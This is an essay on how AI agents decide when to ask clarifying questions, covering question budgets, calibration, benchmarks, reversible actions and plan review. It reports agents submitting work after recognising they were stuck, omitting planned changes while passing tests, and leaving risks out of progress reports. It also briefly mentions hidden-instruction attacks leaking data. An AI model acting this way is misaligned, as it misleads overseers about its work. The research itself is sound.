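Bundling questions into one message works best when the answers are separate facts that the person already knows. Zhang and colleagues' readability score is lower for messages that bundle several questions, but their budget limits the number of messages, and when only one was allowed, 64% of messages were bundles. In the shopping tasks, where customers could give their size and price limit in a single reply, one message kept 93% of the gain from asking. In the other three settings it kept only 20 to 35%. Sending the doubtful folders in one message seems to conflict with the advice to ask one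 answerable thing at a time, but a list of nine folders with a proposed action beside each is easy to answer. The agent should ask separately whether she may dispose of the records.

### The question that a budget blocks

A hard cap on questions may prevent an agent from asking the one that matters. Suppose the storage agent is allowed two questions and uses them to ask what to name the archive and how to format its report. If it then finds a letter in folder 160 from a customer who is suing the firm, it can't ask what to do with the letter.

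The budget results give this worry some support. A one-question limit halved the benefit of asking, and average scores don't measure how serious the resulting mistakes were, since a wrong shirt size may count as much as a wrongly cancelled flight. The review step could also block good questions. In the shopping tasks, it treated the options listed on a product page as the customer's preferences, so it blocked questions about which size she wanted. About 95% of the questions it blocked there concerned requirements the customer had not yet revealed. When the researchers made the reviewer give a specific reason for every block, reward on three models rose by 5.2 points. The same rule appeared to hurt performance on the retail tasks in preliminary tests, so they did not use it there.

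Removing the cap would not guarantee that the agent asks the right question either. Even without a limit, agents in the shopping tasks obtained only 31% of the customers' hidden requirements.

Zhang and colleagues protect some important questions by exempting any confirmation that company policy requires. This helps only if someone foresaw the situation and wrote a rule for it. A rule requiring approval for every deletion would work, but a firm that had never thought about lawsuits might have no rule that applies.

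In principle, penalizing the agent for each question is better than capping the number, because an agent that weighs a question's value against the penalty can still ask a tenth question when the stakes justify it. A cap makes sense mainly when the agent estimates that value badly. When each unit of attention subtracted three points of reward, the three most efficient askers in the experiment did best with two or three questions, and the other five models did best with one. The storage agent's cap could apply only to questions about names and formats, where a wrong guess is easy to fix, so that it can always ask about the lawsuit.

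## How well language-model agents judge when to ask

A hard cap on questions compensates for poor judgement, so whether a developer needs one depends on how well the agent judges when to ask. An agent can misjudge how likely it is to be right, or fail to distinguish decisions that need a question from those that don't. Even if it does both well, it can ask too much or too little because its threshold for asking is set wrongly. The developer needs to know which fault the agent has, because fixing one may not fix the others.

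### Calibration, discrimination and the threshold

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Exactly, for every level of confidence *c*:

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

The storage agent should get 90% of its decisions right when it reports 90% confidence, and 60% right when it reports 60%. If it gets only 60% right when it reports 90%, it is overconfident.

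Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell decisions that need a question from those that don't. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the agent reports more doubt about a randomly chosen decision that needs a question than about a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

Being well calibrated and being able to tell which decisions to ask about are separate abilities, and an agent can have either one alone. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions, and going ahead would be wrong in 50 of them. If it reports 95% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help decide when to ask. Another agent reports 99.9% confidence in the 950 safe decisions and 99% in the other 50. It is badly overconfident about the 50, but if its developer tells it to ask whenever its confidence is below 99.5%, it will ask about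 those 50 and no others.

Most agents are less tidy. Suppose one catches 80% of the decisions that need a question and asks needlessly about 10% of the rest. Its developer can lower the threshold until it catches 95%, but then it asks needlessly about 30% of the rest. A more discerning agent might catch 95% while asking about only 5% of the rest. On average, over the thousand decisions:

| Agent | Useful questions | Needless questions | Mistakes it fails to prevent |
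|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 40 | 95 | 10 |
| Lower threshold | 47.5 | 285 | 2.5 |
| More discerning agent | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 7.5 mistakes but adds 190 needless questions, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless question. The more discerning agent is better than the original no matter how the two harms compare. Half its questions are still needless, because only one decision in 20 needs a question.

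### Stated confidence

The easiest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it for a number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information at that stage. The difference was not always significant. Prompting agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

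*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of getting a confidence score from an agent and found overconfidence in all three. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The scores were still useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they were. A developer can correct the scores using past results. For example, if the agent was right in 60% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence, she can treat a reported 90% as 60%. This fixes the calibration but leaves the cases in the same order, so the agent gets no better at identifying which ones need a question.

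According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that fetch evidence from noisy sources, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. If an agent searches before asking, a successful search spares its principal a question, but a wrong result may leave the agent more confident and less likely to ask.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its tasks. The agent became better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. But it did not clearly learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent could warn its principal that a task looks difficult, but it might not notice when a particular attempt is going wrong. The evidence comes mostly from small models in two text-based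 game worlds, and a test on online shopping was inconclusive.

Also, asking helps only if the principal has something the agent lacks, and a single confidence score doesn't show whether that is the case. If an agent expects to fail because the code is tangled, and its principal knows no more about the code than it does, its low chance of success is not a reason to ask.

### A threshold with a guarantee

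A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes, and the developer has to choose it. If the model is overconfident, it is hard to know how often it will be right at "90%" confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) derives the threshold from data using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

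The KnowNo system controls robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.

To set the cut-off for how probable an option must be, the researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each, which took between an hour and a half and four hours. They noted the probability the model had given each right option. For a target success rate of 85%, they chose a cut-off that about 85% of the right options reached, then made it slightly stricter in case the examples were unrepresentative. If the cut-off is 0.2, the robot in a new scenario keeps every option with a probability of at least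 0.2. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person what remains and asks her to choose.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, the right option has at least an 85% chance of being kept as a candidate. When it is kept, the robot either acts on it or offers it to a person, who picks it. So the robot succeeds at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

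KnowNo asks for help more often when its language model is worse at telling good options from bad ones. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content. With that model, KnowNo still met its target success rate, but it asked for help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L. Conformal prediction sets the right threshold for the chosen success rate, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing the options. A simpler rule that produced equally good plans asked for help in 81% of kitchen scenarios, compared with KnowNo's 67%.

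For longer tasks, the researchers scored each plan by its least confident step, so the target applied to the whole task. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at least once in 92%. Without any help, it succeeded in only 38%.

The guarantee depends on conditions that an office agent would struggle to meet. New scenarios must resemble the examples, but a firm's agent meets new customers and new software every month. The person must also answer faithfully, the text the model reads must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action.

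The guarantee is also an average. A robot that asks in 60 out of 100 scenarios, and gets all of those right, can act wrongly in 15 of the other 40 and still meet an 85% target. The dangerous failures happen when the robot acts without asking. Failures after a question are usually harmless, because the person stops the robot if none of its options is right. The guarantee also counts putting an apple in the wrong bin the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, so someone still has to decide which tasks an 85% success rate is good enough for.

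### Simulating the answer

A value-of-information agent weighs the stakes by multiplying probabilities by gains and losses. For this to work, the model must rank its cases well and its probabilities must be roughly right, whereas a threshold taken from data requires only good ranking.

Dong and colleagues get all the numbers in their formula from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and predicts how the user would answer each candidate question under each possibility. It then re-estimates the probabilities with a hypothetical answer added to the conversation. To keep this manageable, the researchers allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and supplied the lists of questions and actions. Their experiments therefore test the decision to ask, not the ability to think of a good question.

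Besides the guessing games, the researchers tested the method on flight booking and online shopping. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. The flights differed in eight ways, including price, airline and number of stops. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from the requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". In 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule.

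In the guessing games, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 3.65 for the best simple rule. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96 when it could have scored zero by asking nothing, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions. The researchers also compared the probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. Calibration was reasonable for animals and worse for diseases, where the stakes were higher.

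REVOIR, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, generates its own list of possible user intentions instead of starting with a ready-made one. In the storage case, a language model would first propose a handful of intentions that fit the conversation, such as "delete everything" or "delete what the law allows and archive the rest". The model scores how well each one fits, and REVOIR uses the scores as weights. After each user message, it updates the weights and can drop or add intentions.

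REVOIR then simulates asking the user. It drafts several questions, samples an intention according to the weights, and has the model answer each question as a user with that intention. It updates the weights as though the answer were real, drafts some actions, and scores each action against all the intentions. The value of asking is the average score of the best action minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying. REVOIR asks only if this value is higher than that of the best action it could take immediately. If the user can correct an action afterwards, REVOIR also counts the value of the correction.

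In the household test where REVOIR beat a model trained to ask, agents cooked in a simulated home with over 230 objects for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt and 56% for new users. Without any example users in its prompt, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the same groups. That was about as good as asking all the time, with one-eleventh of the questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before touching any object, while its rivals could ask as they went.

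That test gave each question only a tiny penalty for taking up the user's attention, so the penalty can't explain why REVOIR asked so little. REVOIR seems to have judged better which answers would make a difference. But all the methods ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an old model, so the result compares the methods and doesn't measure what current agents can do. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead.

Extra reasoning did little to help models handle ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on such questions at five levels of reasoning effort, with an ordinary prompt that let it reason before deciding what to do. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to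 consider whether they have understood the question.

### Tests with missing information

Tests of frontier agents point to the same weakness. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 coding and database tasks that the best models could usually solve. Specialists hid three to five essential facts in each task. In 42% of these gaps, or "blockers", a value was missing, in 36% the request was ambiguous, and in 22% two instructions contradicted each other. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave the missing fact if the question was about a blocker and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

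On the database tasks, the four models did as follows. Success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that hit a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

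The models did worse on coding. They solved 67% to 85% of the tasks when they had all the facts but 1% to 9% when they had to ask, and none asked about more than 36% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding agents fall back on common engineering practice, which gives them a plausible guess for almost anything.

The sharp drop in success makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent finds each blocker 61% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four in a task only 14% of the time. In an ordinary job, an agent that resolved three of the four might still produce something usable. Newer models have also replaced all four models tested.

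The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on a wrong belief, and giving them a colleague to consult hardly changed that. Gemini asked broad questions on the database tasks but often corrected itself after getting answers. In 45% of Claude's failures to follow the user's intent, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better calibration would not help such an agent, because it has already detected the problem and needs to act on it.

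When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database instructions but could not open the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most blockers became apparent only after work had begun, so a single round of questions at the start would have missed them.

The researchers combined the last two columns of the table into one score, Ask-F1, which is high only if an agent finds most of the blockers and asks few needless questions. Agents that ask about everything score poorly, but the score doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does. In the invented example of a thousand decisions, the original threshold scores 43% and the lower one 25%. The original would still score higher if a single mistake did as much harm as a hundred needless questions, even though the lower threshold would then clearly be better.

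*Beyond Correctness* (2026) directly varied how many questions agents asked when translating ordinary requests into database queries. With no set number, the agents often stopped asking while the request was still ambiguous. Instructing them to ask a set number of questions before answering recovered much of the lost performance, so they had been asking too few. But the questions became less useful as the required number rose. Most concerned a real ambiguity when agents had to ask two, but when they had to ask ten, an average of 4.8 did, while 2.9 were about something unimportant and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

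Agents have less trouble wording questions than recognising when to ask them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, nearly every question the agents asked was specific and answerable, but they often failed to recognise that they needed to ask. They sometimes asked which colour or seating area the user wanted without listing the choices shown on the screen, so the user had to look them up.

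Newer models still have trouble noticing what a user has left out. On information-finding tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked more often than the other models, but in only 23% and 12% of runs. The agents were much better at following a stated wish to be consulted. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review things first and in 16% where the user told them to go ahead.

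The agents also asked more often on harder tasks. On information tasks, they asked in 7.5% of runs when the original version of the request also failed, and in 2.9% when it succeeded. This is some evidence that they can tell when to ask, though they may be responding to difficulty more than to missing information. The link with difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether asking helped. When the researchers compared runs of the same task with and without a question, the runs with a question did better for four models and worse for five. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

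### Training agents to judge better

Poor judgement about asking seems to come partly from training. A developer who rewards an agent only for finished tasks gives it no reason to prefer a question to a lucky guess. Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B by giving it 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and taking away 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

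After training on 120 tasks, the model found more blockers, wasted fewer questions and completed more unseen tasks. Asking more often could not have produced all of these improvements, so the model must have become better at telling when to ask. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

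The reward also sets a threshold for asking. Without the final bonus, a question with probability *p* of hitting a blocker earns 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 25%. The bonus lowers the threshold further. These values don't account for the user's time or the harm a mistake could do, so an agent trained on them may be good at telling which questions will hit a blocker and still ask too often for a busy manager or too rarely for a hospital.

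*CLEAT* also reports gains from training. Its agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and on a mix of vague and complete instructions, its decision whether to ask was correct 84% of the time. Both figures were the highest among the methods the paper compared.

### What happens with real people

Most of these experiments use a language model to play the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators, who agreed with it about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But a simulated user's prompt gives it a definite intention, while a person who types "clear out the old customer files" may not have thought about whether to delete or archive them until the agent asks.

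Clarifying questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people reviewed responses from an AI system, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Participants reported the error in 38% of the faulty responses when the system had asked no clarifying questions and in 30% when it had. At the end of the study, they said they had noticed 50% of the errors when the system hadn't asked questions and 40% when it had.

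The whole difference came from errors close to what the system had asked about. Participants reported 23% of those errors and 37% of errors elsewhere, which is about the same rate as when the system asked no questions. Perhaps people assume that a system will get something right if it has asked about it. If so, clarifying questions have a drawback that value-of-information methods leave out, because they model the person only as someone who answers. The storage agent might ask "delete or archive?", be told "archive", and delete a few folders by mistake, and the user might be less likely to catch the mistake than if the agent had never asked.

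Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance which tasks require clarification. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened with task complexity. Anthropic sees this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

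The doubling alone does not show how well agents judge when to ask. Asking twice as often is proportionate if complex tasks contain twice as many real ambiguities, but too small an increase if they contain ten times as many. An agent that asks more on every hard task may also ask at the wrong step. Gulati and colleagues found that models asked about goals far too late.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude are a rough guide to the questions it failed to ask. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions must have come at points where Claude should have asked, although it may have been unable to tell that something was missing. In another 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

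Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to 9% among experienced users. Anthropic suggests that beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The product asks for approval by default, so part of the change may just be users eventually changing the settings.

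Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have had less to correct, or they may have been watching less closely. When Claude was used through the company's API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so more depends on the agent's own decision to stop when the task is hard.

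Claude itself judged how complex the sessions were and why users interrupted, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not read the conversations. Software may also be a favourable case, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, a supervisor would find it harder to notice that the agent should have asked.

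## Acting on stated assumptions and reversible drafts

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can often make progress without either asking first or committing itself to a guess. In the storage case it has at least five other ways to proceed:

| Method | What the storage agent does | If the employee never replies |
|---|---|---|
| State an assumption and carry on | Archives the files and reports that it took "clear out" to mean "archive" | The files stay in the archive |
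| Prepare a draft for approval | Lists every folder with "delete" or "archive" beside it, ready to run | Nothing changes |
| Act reversibly | Moves the files to a holding folder that it will empty in thirty days | The files disappear after thirty days |
| Do the unambiguous part first | Archives the folders that the firm must keep by law, then asks about the others | The others stay where they are |
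| Present the whole plan | Describes how it will sort the folders and what it will delete, then waits | Nothing changes |

An agent that presents a plan or draft and waits for an answer is still checking in, but it shows the person more than a question alone would. A plan comes before most of the work, so a wrong premise wastes little effort. However, a line in the plan such as "delete folders with no open contract" can look sensible and still be wrong for a particular customer. A draft takes longer to prepare, but it shows what would happen to each folder.

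An agent can also combine these methods. Whether the employee meant "delete" or "archive", she wants the old files out of the live drive, and moving them is easy to reverse. The agent can move them, tell her which meaning it assumes, and give her time to object before acting on that assumption.

### The holding folder in numbers

Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that the employee wants the files kept, and that wrongly deleting them costs the firm $500. A question now costs her $5 instead of $10. The agent moves everything to a holding folder, tells her, and schedules permanent deletion for thirty days later. If she wanted the files kept, putting them back costs $20. If she wanted them deleted, the delay costs $2. The expected cost is

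0.1 × $20 + 0.9 × $2 = $3.80

That is less than the $5 question, and far less than archiving the files for good ($27) or deleting them at once ($50).

The calculation assumes that she notices any mistake in time. If she overlooks it with probability *q*, the files vanish and the firm loses $500, so the expected cost becomes

0.1 × [20(1 − q) + 500q] + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 + 48q

This exceeds $5 when *q* is above 2.5%, so the agent does better to ask if she misses more than one mistake in forty. If a question costs $10, the threshold rises to about one in eight.

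People may well miss more than that. In the *Is That Clear?* experiment, participants failed to report 62% of the errors when the AI system had asked no questions. At that rate, the holding folder would cost $33.56, more than archiving the files without ever asking. Missing customer records may be easier to spot than a broken requirement in a piece of text, so 62% may be too high for this case.

The $3.80 also doesn't include the time she spends checking. If reading the agent's message and looking through the folder takes more than $1.20 of her time, the question is cheaper even if she never misses anything. The $2 for delay could also be far too low if customers have asked the firm to erase their data and the law sets a deadline.

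The agent could instead keep the holding folder until she confirms the deletion. An oversight would then leave unwanted files in storage, costing $30, instead of destroying records the firm needs. But she would still have to answer a question later. Easy corrections reduce the need to ask, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found with REVOIR, but their simulated users were available to correct each wrong answer.

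### What an undo leaves behind

Classical planning research calls an action reversible if further actions can restore the initial state, and *POLAR* (2026) starts from this definition to judge the risk of an agent's actions. Moving two hundred folders on a shared drive is reversible in this sense, but the definition does not cover how the move affects people who use the drive before the folders are moved back.

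*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three stricter conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. To meet them, the storage agent would need a list of where each folder came from, permission to write to all those places, and a holding folder that no outsider can open.

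Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the retention schedule | Act |
| Restorable | Moving files to a private holding folder | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to the drive | Ask every time |
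| Irreversible | Emailing customer records to another company | Never act alone |

One paper gives draft ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools that changed anything, the draft rated 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools the draft had rated restorable, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and rated only two tools in the sample as restorable. The draft and the review agreed on only about half the tools, partly because they were based on different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. The rule "act freely if you can undo it" is therefore less definite than it sounds, and on a strict reading it covers few actions.

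Messages and disclosures do not meet the third condition. Deleting a message removes the text, but anyone who has read it still knows what it said. If the storage agent put customer records in a folder that a contractor could open, it could move them back, but the contractor might already have read them.

An agent's action is harder to undo once other people have built on it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but always erased the colleague's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work. When both had changed the same line, the merge software left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting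 state but destroyed the row. The longer a mistake stands, the more likely someone has built on it. A colleague who finds a customer's folder missing may tell the customer that the firm no longer holds any data, and restoring the folder does not correct what the customer was told.

Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose the agent deletes files from the live drive because the archive has a copy. The next week, it deletes the archive copy because last month's backup has another. Then the backup system overwrites last month's backup, as it does every month. Each deletion was reversible when the agent made it, but the files are now permanently lost. To avoid this, the agent has to check what its earlier steps relied on.

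Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks one such combination. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which included successful attacks using hidden instructions. The rule would have stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. The extra protection came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

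### Building software that can undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to build undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. The paper argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it, so the agent should act first and the person should then keep or reverse the outcome. It compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concedes that checking the process might be better for an audit report.

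Their system, GoEx, offered two ways to undo a database change. It could hold the change open until the user committed to it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but may keep other users waiting. Or it could make the change immediately and have the language model write a reverse operation, which avoids the wait but may fail. GoEx first tested the reverse operation on a small mock database. For files, it used Git, a version-control program that lets users restore earlier versions.

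Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, Patil and colleagues proposed damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much harm a mistake can do. An agent that has to send a Slack message would get the user's credentials for Slack but not for her bank. They also wanted services to offer a "dry run", a preview of what an action would change. Software teams get a similar preview from staging, where they test changes on a separate copy of a system before releasing them.

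Researchers have since refined these ideas, but few agent systems include them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Systems that have one differ in when they consider reversing an action. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse a batch of them. *POLAR* works out how reversible an action is before it runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require a compensating action for every action with side effects, though it acknowledges that some have none. It also warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

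Designers also have to decide how to handle actions they don't know how to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every tool call and, after a failure, looks for an action to compensate for each one. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no side effects, which is harmless for a search tool but dangerous for one that sends money. Waghmare and Sufi do the opposite and treat an unrecognised tool as irreversible, which leads to more approval requests but less dangerous mistakes.

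An undo feature may not cover the action an agent is about to take. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt so that the user can restore files to an earlier state. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints cover changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes with shell commands, such as those for moving and deleting files. Checkpoints expire after about 30 days by default, and they usually omit edits by subagents, the helper agents that do part of the work. Yet one of Claude Code's permission modes lets the agent run those move and delete commands in the user's working directory without asking. A storage agent that used these commands would need to keep its own record of where every folder had been.

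### Approving the whole plan

When an action can't be undone, a person has to see it before it happens. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent explores the files and writes a plan, and in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user approves. The user can edit the plan or send it back with comments. When approving it, they also choose whether to review each later edit or let the agent continue without routine prompts. Anthropic introduced the mode because users tuned out repeated permission prompts, and it reports that users most want to judge the overall strategy. Users reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

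A rejection rate doesn't show how carefully people read the plans they accept. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. Another barely reviewed finished code because the plan had already shown it. Plan review and undo can therefore weaken each other if people skip the plan because they can check the result later, then don't check the result because they approved the plan.

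Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to question. It lists the agent's assumptions separately, gives the evidence for each or marks it as unsupported, and lets the user comment on any passage. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Waypoint they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6, and 15 corrections to how the software should behave, compared with 7. But reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average instead of 8. The developers were also more willing to let the agent proceed when they used Waypoint, although they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

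Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that participants had added to the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Better review only partly explains the difference, because Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan. One agent with an ordinary plan passed every test of the required behaviour despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. Someone still has to check whether the agent followed the plan, even after approving it.

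People can also make an agent's plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Participants' involvement helped fix flawed plans and execution errors, but it lowered the quality of the plan in some tasks. Participants also did not learn when to trust the outcome, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible.

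Plan approval helps most when the reviewer knows something the agent can't find. One practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only in someone's head. In the storage case, the employee may know that the accounts team is about to be audited, and a plan that includes "delete invoices older than six years" gives her a reason to mention it.

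### Buried assumptions

A stated assumption is of little use if nobody finds it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader could learn about an agent's work from its reports. They asked 4,799 questions across 37 coding tasks, covering matters such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. A reader with the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while a reader with only the reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one case, the agent had discovered that changing a password could crash the site for a user logged in on another device, but its progress reports never conveyed this.

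More often, the report mentioned the fact but gave too little detail. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the lost information to this. Briefly mentioning a missing fact did not measurably help, but adding supporting evidence raised the score by 19 percentage points over a brief mention. The readers were language models, so the results measure what the reports contained, and a busy person who skims may take in less.

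An agent can label an assumption and still fail to ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn engineering briefs into specifications for design software. When the researchers let one agent ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings but also asked 45 questions about complete briefs. When they let it ask only about items it had tagged "assumed", it stopped asking about complete briefs, but it lost three correct results because it didn't ask about the tagged items.

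Another AI model could search the agent's work for hidden assumptions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. In one example, an agent tidying up after a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Organising the evidence by activity helped most models, but even the best scored only about half the available marks for identifying the decision the user should have verified.

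The objection is therefore strong when the agent makes many assumptions and reports them in passing, but much weaker when only one assumption matters and the agent states it first. The storage agent needs only two sentences to tell the employee that it has moved two hundred folders to the holding folder, assuming she wants them deleted, and that it will delete them in thirty days unless she moves them back.

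### Wasted work

Undoing an agent's work doesn't recover the time spent on it, even if it restores the files. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how users can revise a task while an agent is working on it, treats the time and computation already spent as sunk costs. The agent can weigh this potential waste against the cost of asking. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong and a question costs $5, it should ask only when a mistake would waste more than $50, including cleanup. This assumes that someone will catch the mistake at the end.

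More is at risk when later steps depend on the assumption. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing clarifying questions in programming, makes this point about code, where further development may build on an unnoticed misreading. The agent can limit the loss by showing a rough version early, or by starting with work that it will need however the request is interpreted. Neither helps much if the deadline leaves no time to start again.

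### Anchoring on the draft

People who see a starting point tend to stay close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. An employee who receives a list of two hundred folders marked "delete" may change a few marks without considering whether the firm should delete anything.

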